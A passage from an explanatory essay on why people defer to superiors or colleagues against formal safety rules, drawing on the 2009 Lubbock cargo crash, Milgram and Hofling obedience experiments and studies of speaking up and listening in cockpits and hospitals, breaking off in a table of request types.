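# How rank and peer norms override formal rules in organisations

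## What does it mean for rank or colleagues to override a formal rule?

A formal mandate is an organisation's written rule about who must check a piece of work, who may refuse it or who can stop it. Pilots, for example, have a mandate to abandon a dangerous landing, and hospital staff may have one to halt an operation. People often leave their mandates unused when a superior wants to carry on or when colleagues treat the rule as optional. Rank or colleagues override a rule when it stays in force but the person it binds follows a superior's wishes or colleagues' habits instead.

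### The accident at Lubbock

Before dawn on 27 January 2009, a cargo plane that Empire Airlines flew for FedEx crashed short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas. Both pilots survived, the captain with serious injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the flight in *Crash During Approach to Landing* (2011).

The first officer, the junior of the two pilots, was flying the approach through freezing drizzle while the captain monitored. She called for the flaps, the wing surfaces that let an aircraft fly slowly. The right flaps did not move, and the left ones extended only partway. "We have no flaps," the captain said, and used a flashlight to check the circuit breakers behind her seat. Neither pilot watched the airspeed. It fell to 125 knots, below the published minimum of 143 for flying in ice without flaps. At about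 900 feet, the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off. Company policy after a stick shaker warning was a go-around, which means adding power, climbing away and starting the approach again.

Ten seconds later the first officer asked, "should I go around?" The captain answered "no" and then "keep descending". She told him in a strained voice that they were getting close, and when he offered to finish the landing she said "yes please", but she never raised the go-around again. The stall warning came back, now with an automated command to pull up, and the aircraft hit the ground 47 seconds after her question.

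She later told investigators that the question had been her way of saying, "without stepping on toes", that she wanted to go around. She had not pressed the point because she felt that the captain had a good reason and she trusted his decisions. After he took the controls, she thought she should suggest it again, but she could not explain why she had not.

Her silence was one part of the accident. The NTSB gave the crew's failure to maintain a safe airspeed as the probable cause, and listed the captain's decision to continue, the crew's poor teamwork and fatigue among the contributing factors. It also judged that a go-around would probably have prevented the crash. *Assert Yourself* (Werfelman, 2011) describes a similar exchange during a Continental Airlines landing at Houston in 1996. The captain rejected the first officer's request to go around, and the first officer let the matter drop.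 Twelve of the 87 people on board received minor injuries.

### Authority gradient

The first reason the NTSB gave for the Lubbock first officer's failure to insist was a "steep authority gradient in the cockpit". An authority gradient is the difference in rank, status or perceived expertise between people who must decide together. It is steep when the junior person finds it hard to challenge the senior one. The difference can have an effect even if it is only perceived. Albright's guide for pilots, *authority gradient*, includes "perceived or actual" differences in its definition.

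The captain at Lubbock had nearly 14,000 flying hours and thirty years' experience of icing, and colleagues called him a "guru". The first officer had about 2,100 hours, only 130 of them in that type of aircraft. He had told her at the start of their trip to tell him if she saw him do anything wrong, and she described him as someone she would feel comfortable speaking up to. A gradient can evidently be steep even when nobody behaves badly. Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) argue in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* that people have wrongly blamed the macho captain or the timid first officer for deference that comes from status generalisation, in which people's general social standing shapes their influence in a group. The same process operates between men and women or between officers and enlisted soldiers. Formal rank is therefore only part of the gradient. In hospitals, as *Against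 Hierarchy* describes, profession, seniority, gender and ethnicity all affect where a person stands.

Writers on aviation usually trace the phrase "trans-cockpit authority gradient" to the British ergonomist Elwyn Edwards in the 1970s. The original text is hard to find, so the credit rests on later citations. In *Trans-cockpit authority gradient* (2023), a thread on a pilots' forum, a researcher writing an academic work on the subject dated the idea to "1975 or 1988", had found only references to it, and asked for the source. Respondents offered accident cases, and one offered to search a private archive, but nobody supplied the text. The earlier date fits better with the NTSB's remark that researchers have examined the issue since the late 1970s. Medicine adopted the concept from aviation through the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, according to *The anatomy of clinical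 decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*.

It is hard to measure how much harm the gradient does, because rank is tied to other factors. Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents*, studied 841 accidents and safety-critical incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. Captains and first officers normally take turns at the controls, so each flies about half the time, but significantly more of the events and deaths occurred with the captain flying. When the captain flies, the first officer is responsible for catching the captain's mistakes, and a reluctance to correct a superior would produce this pattern. So would overload, since a captain who is busy handling the aircraft has less attention left for commanding it. Becker and Ayton consider their results consistent with both explanations.

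### Evidence and disapproval

In 1955 the American psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence, which may help explain why a person who knows a rule still gives way to others. Informational influence occurs when a person treats what others say or do as evidence of what is true. Normative influence occurs when a person goes along with others to meet their expectations and avoid their displeasure. Deutsch and Gerard had volunteers compare the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Volunteers who answered anonymously copied the errors less often than those who answered face to face, which suggested that fear of disapproval played a part. The anonymous volunteers still copied some errors, even though no one could hold a dissenting answer against them.

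The first officer at Lubbock said she did not want to step on toes, which is normative influence, and that she trusted the captain had a good reason, which is informational influence. In a British study of 249 airline pilots cited by the NTSB, nearly 40 per cent of the first officers had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern. They gave similar reasons, including a wish to avoid conflict and deference to the captain's experience.

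Deferring to experience can be sensible, because a captain with a hundred times the practice in ice will often see something that a newcomer misses. But when the captain says only "no", the junior has to guess the reasons. At Lubbock the first officer assumed the captain had sound reasons for refusing to go around. He later told investigators that problems had started piling up and that he "just wanted to land as soon as possible". He also cited the ice, the runway and the flaps, but the NTSB found that none of this justified continuing. A go-around rule spares a crew from weighing such things at 900 feet, and the first officer gave up that protection when she took the captain's answer as evidence that continuing was sound.

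An order from a superior usually conveys both information and a threat of displeasure, and people can seldom tell from accident records which of the two led someone to obey. Experiments can separate them. In *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, participants played an assistant physician who had to choose between two diseases. They saw the patient's symptoms and the diagnoses that other physicians had already entered in the record, which often conflicted with the symptoms. The experimenters varied the rank of those physicians separately from the quality of their information. Participants gave more weight to a diagnosis from a higher-ranking physician, and rank mattered most when the diagnosis contradicted the symptoms.

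For *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, Fabre and colleagues (2022) ran a smaller experiment in which they gave young first officers a series of landing decisions and paired them with a captain. In moderately risky cases, the first officers became bolder as soon as they had a captain beside them, before they knew what he would do. In highly risky cases, they became bolder again when they learned that he had chosen to land. This second shift was larger among those who rated the captain as more authoritarian, but was not clearly related to how trustworthy they found him. Taken at face value, the result favours the normative route. But with only 17 participants, the true correlation for trust could easily be fairly strong even though the measured one was near zero (0.11), so the study is better evidence that a captain's authority matters than that trust does not.

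Colleagues of equal rank use the same two routes. A peer norm is a shared, usually unwritten expectation among colleagues about how things are done. In 1990, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues separated descriptive norms, which are what people see others do, from injunctive norms, which are what people think others approve of. Suppose a new pilot notices that most captains at the airline carry on with untidy approaches. This descriptive norm works largely as evidence, because the pilot infers that something experienced people do every week is probably safe. If the pilot also believes that colleagues regard a go-around as a sign of poor flying, that is an injunctive norm, and going against it harms the pilot's reputation. The two can conflict, as when everyone skips a check that everyone thinks they ought to do. A manager who complains loudly about how common the skipping is will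 then strengthen the descriptive norm while trying to invoke the injunctive one.

The Lubbock crash is weaker evidence about peers than about rank. One pilot recalled that the captain occasionally cut corners, but the NTSB did not report that Empire's pilots as a group ignored the go-around rule. When a group does come to ignore a rule, its members may stop seeing this as a breach, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalisation of deviance. The organisation may also keep its official rules largely separate from its daily work, which sociologists call decoupling.

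### A working test

People break rules for many reasons, and it would be a mistake to put every unused power down to social pressure. A case counts as an override when four conditions hold:

1. The person knew the rule.
2. The rule applied to the situation.
3. The person had the formal power to follow it.
4. A social cue, such as a superior's order or colleagues' example, or a social cost, such as their displeasure, explains the failure better than the alternatives do.

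Most disputes will concern the fourth condition. One way to judge it is to imagine the same person with the same knowledge, time and pay, but with the superior absent or in favour of the rule. If that person would have followed the rule, the social explanation is a good one.

The first officer meets the first condition because she told investigators that a stick shaker "would be a go-around situation" and that this was company policy. She also meets the second, since the aircraft was too slow and off course. It is less clear whether she meets the third. Under Empire's handbook, the pilot flying was to call and begin a go-around, and she was the pilot flying. But the captain held final responsibility for the flight, and another passage in the handbook assigned the call for a missed approach to him. His "no" could be seen as a lawful order that left her no power to use, but a captain's authority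 to depart from procedure exists for safety, and the NTSB saw no sign that he considered this an emergency. Her position was even weaker once he had taken the controls, because the handbook had no guidance on whether the monitoring pilot could call a go-around. The clearest part of the override therefore lasted about seven seconds, from his refusal to the handover.

The best evidence on the fourth condition is her own account, but she gave it after the crash and admitted that she could not fully explain her silence. The NTSB also blamed her minimal training in assertiveness, and she was struggling with heavy control forces. Still, she asked for the go-around and dropped the request when he said "no", so it is hard to believe that she would have continued if he had said yes.

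The captain broke the same rule, and his case fails the test. Nobody above him or beside him was urging him to land.

The conditions distinguish an override from rival explanations such as ignorance, which fails the first. Empire's flight followers, the staff who released its aircraft for departure, had no rule in mind for anyone to override. They believed that this type of plane could handle freezing rain and drizzle, although its flight manual included a warning that such weather could overwhelm the ice protection.

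A person who knows a rule and wants to follow it may not have time to do so. The first officer said that once the captain had decided to continue, there was not enough time to work through the flap checklist. But the captain was partly responsible for the lack of time, since a go-around would have given them enough. An investigator who looked only at the missing checklist would overlook the captain's earlier refusal to go around.

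Financial incentive is harder to illustrate from Lubbock, because both pilots said that the company did not press them to arrive on time. A clearer example would be a captain who continues a bad approach to earn a punctuality bonus and would do the same alone in the cockpit. Fear for one's career is a borderline case. If a first officer keeps quiet because an annoyed captain might write a bad report, the loss may be financial, but it depends on the captain's displeasure, so the case belongs with the social ones.

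Finally, a rule may be unworkable. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's vice chairman, dissented from the Lubbock report partly because it contradicted itself. The majority held that the captain should have gone around, which meant climbing back through the icing, but also recommended a ban on deliberately operating such aircraft in those conditions. Under that ban, the captain could not have gone around without breaking the rule. No such ban applied in 2009, and Hart himself thought that the conditions were flyable and that the captain should have gone around.

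## Will people follow a superior against a rule they know?

People often follow a superior against a rule they know. In experiments, the share who do so ranges from about a tenth to nearly everyone, depending heavily on the setting. Nobody can rerun the Lubbock approach with a captain who wanted to go around, but experimenters can come close by putting many people in the same position, having someone of higher rank give a bad order, and comparing what happens in different settings.

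### The telephone order

In the 1960s the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested nurses on real hospital wards without telling them. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith, from the psychiatry department, telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten, then told the nurse to give 20 mg to a patient named Mr Jones, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived, in about ten minutes. The pills were inert, and a hidden observer stepped in before any patient could receive one.

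Obeying meant ignoring four safeguards. Hospital rules barred staff from giving medication on a telephoned instruction. The drug was not on the ward's stock list. The dose was twice the maximum on the label. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith or could confirm that he was a doctor. Even so, 21 of the 22 went to give the drug, and only one asked who he was and why he was on the ward.

The researchers interviewed the nurses within about half an hour. Of the 21 who complied, about half had not noticed that the dose was too high, so on the overdose they were careless rather than deferential. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors habitually gave orders by telephone, despite the ban, and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. The ban had therefore lost much of its force before Dr Smith rang, and his call tested ward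 custom as well as a doctor's authority.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. All 21 students and 10 of the 12 graduates said they would refuse. The comparison is rough, because these were different people, mostly students, and they had no impatient doctor on the phone. But a 2025 survey by Mazzocco and colleagues, reported by Simply Psychology, had a similar result. The 414 adults surveyed predicted much less obedience than the psychologist Stanley Milgram had found in his shock experiments, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them Milgram's result did not significantly change what they predicted for themselves. So when an employer asks staff whether they would refuse an unsafe order, the answers are not very reliable.

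### A familiar drug and colleagues to ask

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a second version of the experiment. Their caller also ordered an overdose by telephone, but he used the name of a physician the nurses knew, and the drug was Valium, which was familiar to them. The nurses could talk to their colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose.

Because both samples were small, the true rate of compliance could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to almost 100 per cent in Hofling's setting, and from about 1 to 35 per cent in Rank and Jacobson's. These ranges are still far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

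In both experiments a doctor ordered a nurse to give too much of a drug, so the difference in formal rank was much the same. Yet 21 of Hofling's 22 nurses obeyed, while most of those in the later experiment did not. Rank alone therefore cannot explain Hofling's result. It seems to have prevailed there because the nurses had little else on which to base a decision.

Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so they could not tell which one mattered. The doctor's familiar name seems least likely to explain the refusals, since a known doctor ought to carry more authority than a stranger, although a nurse may also find a known doctor easier to question. Nurses who knew the drug could judge the dose themselves and no longer had to treat the doctor's word as the best evidence available. Colleagues could confirm a nurse's doubts and make the nurse feel less alone in refusing. The decade between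 the experiments may also have mattered, if nurses had become more willing to refuse.

### Milgram's variations

Milgram varied the setting more systematically in experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. He told each volunteer to act as a teacher and punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks that rose from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, the learner cried out from another room while an experimenter stayed with the teacher and told him to continue.

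Milgram ran 23 versions, most of them with 40 people or fewer. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, to estimate the effect of each feature while allowing for the others. These are some of the counts they took from Milgram's records:

| Version | Gave the 450-volt shock |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room, but leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 |
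| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give conflicting directions | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge obedience | 29 of 40 |
| Learner takes part only on condition that he can leave | 16 of 40 |
| A fellow teacher gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

In the last row, very few people gave the highest shock when nobody directed them to. Obedience also fell when the experimenter left the room. But physical distance can't always be decisive, because Hofling's doctor gave his order by telephone. The nurses were doing a familiar job in which they normally acted on doctors' orders, whereas Milgram's volunteers had no such routine.

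Disagreement between authorities had a large effect. When one experimenter told the teachers to stop and the other told them to continue, only a fifth went to the end. The teachers could stop without defying authority altogether, because one of two equally ranked experimenters had told them to.

In Milgram's experiments, fellow teachers who refused to continue reduced obedience even more, much as a single ally made people less likely to go along with a wrong majority in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Fellow teachers who urged obedience raised it only slightly, perhaps because most people were already obeying. But in another version, the experimenter let the group choose the shock level, and only 7 of 40 participants went to 450 volts even though the other teachers kept pushing for higher shocks. Peers therefore did more to help people defy an order than to make them give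 severe shocks without one.

These volunteers were not breaking an organisation's written rule, and the nearest equivalent was the learner's condition that he could leave when he wanted. Sixteen of the 40 teachers still continued to the maximum shock, fewer than in the standard version, but Haslam and colleagues could not confirm that the condition made a difference. Obedience was very high when someone else gave the shocks, which is also relevant to organisations, where many people contribute to a breach without carrying out the final act. A clerk who prepares the papers for an unsafe job is rather like the teacher who only read out the words.

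Milgram's numbers should be treated with some caution because his groups were small, some participants doubted that the shocks were real, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script.

The psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009. He stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demanded to leave, to limit the strain on participants. Most of Milgram's subjects who passed that point had gone on to the end. In the basic version, 70 per cent of Burger's 40 participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent. Grzyb and Dolinski also stopped at 150 volts in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), and 36 of the 40 people in the usual role pressed every switch.

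A peer's refusal seemed to have less influence in Burger's study than in Milgram's. Burger had a supposed fellow teacher refuse at 90 volts in front of another 30 participants, and 63 per cent of them were still ready to go on. He used one refuser, whereas Milgram used two, and he could not see what his participants would have done at higher voltages. Even with these limits, his result is a reason not to assume that one colleague's refusal will usually be enough to stop others from obeying.

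### Orders or a shared cause

Milgram thought that obedient people come to see themselves as agents of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the results. In 2012, the psychologists Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith argued instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose. They asked social psychologists and students to judge how far participants in each of 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was generally higher in the versions where the raters expected participants to identify with the experimenter.

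The experimenter's prompts offer some support for this view. He had four to use in order when a participant hesitated. One was that the experiment required them to continue, and the last was that they had no other choice. In Burger's replication, nobody who heard the last prompt went on. If people simply obeyed orders, the most direct order should have worked best. But the experimenter used it only on the most stubborn participants, those who had already resisted three times.

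People also give mixed explanations for their own obedience. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), a judge who did not know the study's purpose sorted participants' reasons for following orders to shock another person, and found "for science" reasons in 31 of 70 cases. Other participants cited respect for authority or said that the pain was bearable. People may prefer "for science" in hindsight because it is a more flattering reason than "because he told me to".

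Obedience in Milgram's experiment fell sharply when the experimenter left the room, even though the research was just as valuable without him there. This is harder to explain if people obey only because they believe in the cause. Supporters of the identification account could answer that people identify less with a leader who has gone. Neither side has ruled out the other's mechanism, and both probably operate. Hofling's caller gave an order, but he also appealed to an urgent medical need that any nurse would care about. The distinction matters in a workplace because an employee who breaks a rule for a cause may feel no pressure to do so, and protecting that employee from an angry boss would then do little good.

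### The superior's manner

Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, tested how much it matters whether a superior welcomes or discourages questions. They taught 55 medical students on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The researchers randomly assigned students to a surgeon who said things like "Your opinion is important" or to one who said things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time."

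Later the surgeon told the student to cut without burning. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82 per cent), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30 per cent). The groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or level of training. All the students had just learned the correct sequence, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the gap.

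*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015) found a much smaller difference. The researchers put 34 anaesthesia trainees in a simulated airway emergency with a consultant who acted in either a strict or an open manner. The consultant made clearly wrong decisions, giving the trainees four opportunities to object, and the researchers scored how firmly each trainee did so. The median best score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). With so few trainees, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But hints and questions receive low scores on this scale, and the typical trainee in both groups fell short of a direct challenge.

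In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered anaesthesia trainees to transfuse blood into a patient who had refused it under any circumstances on religious grounds. Most trainees complied, and most did not question the order even in a team without a strict hierarchy. Unlike a disputed judgement about technique, the patient's refusal gave them little reason to think the supervisor might know better.

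These results may differ because the superiors behaved differently. The discouraging surgeon told students not to ask questions and the encouraging one said their opinions were valued, whereas Friedman's two consultants differed in general style. A specific invitation to speak up may work better than friendliness, although nobody has compared the two directly in these experiments. Even a specific invitation can fail, as the captain's did at Lubbock. The tasks also differed. It is easier to recognise and name a skipped step that one has just learned than a poor decision during a crisis.

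People may also follow a superior's wrong order when colleagues are present. In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) studied 48 teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerous heart rhythm. An actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong dose of a drug and the wrong way of giving it. Half the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to comply when the actor was more domineering, but the researchers rated the actor's manner afterwards instead of assigning it at random, so a team's timidity may have encouraged the actor to be domineering. Compliance rates also differed between hospitals, which suggests that people bring local habits into the simulation.

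*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) examined what people do when they recognise a danger but hesitate to confront a superior. The 59 students, in respiratory therapy and paramedicine, assisted an actor playing a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube while the patient's oxygen level fell. All of them realised that something was wrong, and 38 challenged the doctor directly while 21 did not. One of those 21 remarked that a reading of 74 per cent was "a little low", and on average the group made more suggestions and read out the oxygen level more often than the students who challenged the doctor.

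The actor was prepared to tell students who objected that what happened was ultimately his responsibility. All 21 students who failed to challenge him heard this, and some then backed away from the bedside. But 28 others challenged him after hearing it, and one replied that everyone there was responsible for the patient.

Violato and colleagues also put a distressed relative in some of the scenes. With a relative present, 25 of 29 students challenged the doctor, compared with 13 of 30 without one. The researchers had expected the distraction to make a challenge less likely, but the relative may have made the patient's interests harder to ignore. Milgram's subjects likewise obeyed less when the learner sat in the same room.

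### Rank as a sign of competence

Besides deferring to a superior's actual experience, people may infer ability from the title alone. Milanovich et al. gave student aviators biographies of two colleagues that were identical except that one was called a pilot and the other a copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability, and expected the pilot to be a better teacher.

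This helps to explain why some nurses noticed Hofling's overdose and complied anyway. The caller's title, if genuine, was evidence of medical training, but not evidence that he had read the label or remembered the dose correctly. A person who treats rank as evidence of general competence will tend to explain away a superior's mistake, and may see no breach to object to. However, the aviators were rating people on paper, so the experiment cannot show how strongly the same assumption affects experienced crews who have watched each other work.

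### Real careers and real danger

Simulations may underestimate how often people defer, because a trainee who challenges an actor will not have to work beside that person for the next three years or ask them for a reference. They may also overestimate it, because no real patient is at risk, and someone who would stop a real doctor may let a simulated mistake continue. Nobody knows which error is larger.

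Participants may also guess what the researchers want. Violato's students had practised speaking up in a training exercise about two weeks earlier, and a few seemed to realise during the scene that it would end only if they challenged the doctor. That might have made them bolder than they would be at work. But deference to rank can also carry over into a simulation. In *Facing hierarchy*, a study of trainee doctors in a simulated obstetric case, a more senior trainee whom they knew played the supervising physician. One participant still explained not challenging her by saying that "she's a staff" and "I'm in a training program".

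Hofling avoided some of these problems by using real wards and nurses who did not know he was watching. But he tested a single order and stopped each nurse before anyone came to harm. Neither his 95 per cent nor Rank and Jacobson's 11 per cent estimates how often nurses follow dangerous orders in practice. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, instead sent questionnaires to 500 nurses about real orders they had thought could harm a patient. Such answers depend on memory and on who chooses to reply.

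Historical cases can at least show what people did in real jobs with real patients. *Nurses and subordination* examines the testimony of mental nurses who had administered aversion therapy to patients for what psychiatrists then called sexual deviations. Many of these nurses stayed in junior grades for their whole careers and were not seeking promotion, so ambition does not explain most of their obedience. They may still have feared dismissal or a doctor's anger on the next shift.

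## Do junior staff stay silent, or do senior staff fail to listen?

Junior staff stay silent and senior staff fail to listen, often on the same flight. Airline crew report keeping quiet about half the time when they have something to raise, yet in recordings of real accidents someone nearly always mentions a danger. These findings are compatible because the first measures how often individuals stay silent, while the second measures how often anyone on board speaks up at all. Together they suggest that juniors often speak late or in hints, and that what they say depends partly on how they expect a senior to respond.

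### Errors that nobody challenged

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (NTSB, 1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the agency had found the crew at least partly at fault. Of the 302 errors it counted, 232 were primary errors, such as flying too low or skipping a checklist. The other 70 were failures by a colleague to monitor or challenge a primary error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the primary error as a cause of the accident.

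A colleague who doesn't challenge an error may have noticed it and said nothing, or may not have noticed it. Only the first case counts as staying silent, since a pilot who hasn't noticed a wrong altitude isn't withholding anything. The NTSB could not tell from its records which had happened.

First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures, about the share that the division of work would produce even if deference to captains played no part. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of these accidents, which left the first officer to do the monitoring. More than half of the first officers were also in their first year in the role, and inexperience makes it harder both to spot a mistake and to object to one.

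Errors in tactical decisions, such as whether to abandon an approach, made up 22 per cent of the primary errors but 40 per cent of those that the NTSB recorded as unchallenged. Procedural errors made up 31 per cent of the primary errors but 16 per cent of the unchallenged ones. The kind of error that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to change plans when the situation called for it.

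The NTSB suggested several reasons. A procedural slip usually has a remedy that nobody can dispute. If the captain forgets to switch on the transponder before take-off, the first officer can point it out. Before challenging a decision, the first officer must conclude that the captain's judgement is wrong, and the captain may take the remark as an attack on their authority. Omissions also make it hard to know when to speak. A wrong action attracts attention, but when a captain fails to go around, nothing happens to prompt an objection. The first officer can hope for seconds or even minutes that the captain is about to act.

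This reasoning is plausible, but the NTSB did not test it. Omissions are also harder to notice, so the pattern could partly reflect errors that nobody saw.

### Silence in surveys

Survey respondents can report whether they noticed a problem, which accident files cannot show. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew, who said they had stayed silent on half of the past occasions when they had a reason to speak up. Silence was most common among first officers and among pursers, who lead the cabin crew. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. The first two concern how other people would react, but operational pressure could also mean a lack of time.

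The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN) co-sponsored "Silence Kills 2.0", a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and health-care administrators, and published the main results in *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026). Of those surveyed, 32 per cent said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, compared with 10 per cent in the original 2005 survey. Among those who saw colleagues break rules, 47 per cent said they confronted the person directly and expressed their concerns completely, as did 53 per cent of those who saw mistakes. The others did not necessarily stay silent, since a nurse might have only hinted at the concern or gone to the ward manager instead.

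The other sponsor was Crucial Learning, a company that sells training in difficult conversations. Its cofounder Joseph Grenny co-led the new research and co-wrote the original study, *Silence Kills* (Maxfield, Grenny and colleagues, 2005). The company now uses the results to promote its courses, and people who sign up for its free lesson series, *4 Crucial Conversations*, can ask to discuss training for their organisation. A training company benefits if silence turns out to be common and curable. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want independent confirmation, especially of the finding that people who speak up fully see better patient outcomes, since the respondents themselves reported both the speaking up and the outcomes.

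All these surveys also depend on memory. People may forget the routine occasions when they spoke up and a colleague fixed the problem, which would make silence look more common than it is. They may also be reluctant to admit they kept quiet, which would make it look less common.

### What crews said before accidents

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) avoided relying on people's memories by using transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants went through more than 14,000 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers and marked those that raised a hazard or expressed concern, leaving out routine exchanges such as checklists. For each concern, they looked for a response in the next three remarks. They gave 2 points for immediate action, 1 for verbal agreement, 0 if the others ignored the concern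 and −1 if they rejected it, then averaged the scores for each flight.

In all but two of the accidents, someone in the crew raised a hazard. In one of the exceptions, Air India 182, a bomb destroyed the plane, so the crew may have had nothing to notice. On average, about one remark in seven was about a hazard. So it is hard to argue that accidents usually happen because nobody speaks up. But the count includes hazards that captains raised, so it does not show that a junior crew member spoke up on every flight.

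In 33 of the accidents, crews repeatedly responded poorly to concerns, and juniors received less favourable responses than captains. On TWA Flight 514 in 1974, the first officer said of the altimeter reading, "I hate the altitude jumping around." The captain did not address the remark, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

In 82 accidents, however, every coded response was favourable. Some of these crews faced problems that no conversation could solve. On SAS Flight 751, the first officer reported engine trouble several times and the crew recognised it, but the engines had taken in ice and the crew could not restore them. Other crews ran out of time. A US Air Force co-pilot mentioned a "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but they could not respond quickly enough to avoid a fatal crash. Verbal agreement also counted as favourable, even if nobody then did anything useful.

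Noort and colleagues also examined whether poor listening discourages people from speaking again. They report that crews raised fewer hazards on flights with poorer listening, and that this held for juniors in particular. The effect was small, with differences in listening accounting for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how much crews spoke up. Because they compared whole flights, their result cannot establish that the rebuffs came before the silence.

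Finally, they examined power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal authority as legitimate or unavoidable. They gave each flight the published score for the country where its airline was registered. The odds that a junior's remark would raise a hazard were about a third lower when the score was 50 points higher, while captains in high-scoring countries raised hazards more often. But juniors' concerns did not receive clearly worse responses in those countries. Culture may therefore affect what juniors are willing to say more than how captains react to it. The scores are a crude measure, though, because they describe countries and the researchers did not know individual pilots' nationalities.

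### Good and bad listening

Noort's scale ranks rejection below being ignored, which makes little sense when the concern is mistaken. In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, an analysis of 45 crashes and near misses, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) instead judged listening by whether people engaged with a concern. A good listener might act on it, ask a question, add information or decline for a considered reason. Poor listeners dismissed the concern, or agreed aloud but did not follow through, which Pandolfo and colleagues call token listening. One pilot, for example, told a controller he was "climbing immediately" when he was descending.

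Disagreement can be part of a useful exchange. After engines broke away from a Trans-Air Service cargo plane over France in 1992, the first officer suggested landing at a military airfield. The captain said the runway was too short. The first officer asked the controller how long it was. When the controller said 4,000 metres, the captain changed his mind, and they landed safely. A scale based only on the captain's first answer would wrongly count this as a failure to listen.

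A third party can also get a listener to take a dismissed concern seriously. In 1999 the crew of United 1448 got lost in fog after landing and ended up at the edge of an active runway. They told the controller, who had no ground radar and believed they were somewhere else. She cleared another plane for take-off, and it passed close overhead. When the United crew tried again, she told them, "please don't talk." She then cleared US Airways 2998 to go, but its crew refused to take off until someone had worked out where the United aircraft was. Their refusal led the controller to question the United crew and establish their position. The US Airways crew did not need to convince her first, as the United crew did, because they could keep their own aircraft off the runway.

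Such open dismissal seems to be rare. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* describes how three people used Pandolfo's categories to code 110 further incidents. Each found about 1,600 examples of someone acting on a concern or confirming an instruction, but they found only 4, 6 and 16 of dismissal. They also disagreed about which remarks were dismissive; their agreement score was 0.19, where 1 is perfect. These incidents were more recent than most of Noort's, and the transcripts included controllers, whose conversations with pilots consist largely of instructions and confirmations. The low count therefore does not contradict Noort's 33 accidents, but nobody has a dependable figure for how often seniors fail to listen.

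The question is hard to answer partly because few researchers have observed listening directly. In *Safety listening in organizations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) reviewed 57 publications and found that researchers relied heavily on surveys and interviews about whether people felt heard. In the doctoral thesis *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) analysed 412 incidents and found that good listening helped crews regain an accurate understanding of their situation, and that crews who regained it had less severe outcomes. This is consistent with listening preventing harm, though crews may also find it easier to listen well in milder emergencies.

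### Hints

A remark can raise a hazard without making clear what the speaker wants done about it. This kind of softening is known as mitigated speech. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight short descriptions of incidents in which a colleague had made an error. The pilots wrote down exactly what they would say. Fischer and Orasanu sorted the requests into six types, which they illustrated with a storm ahead:

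| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
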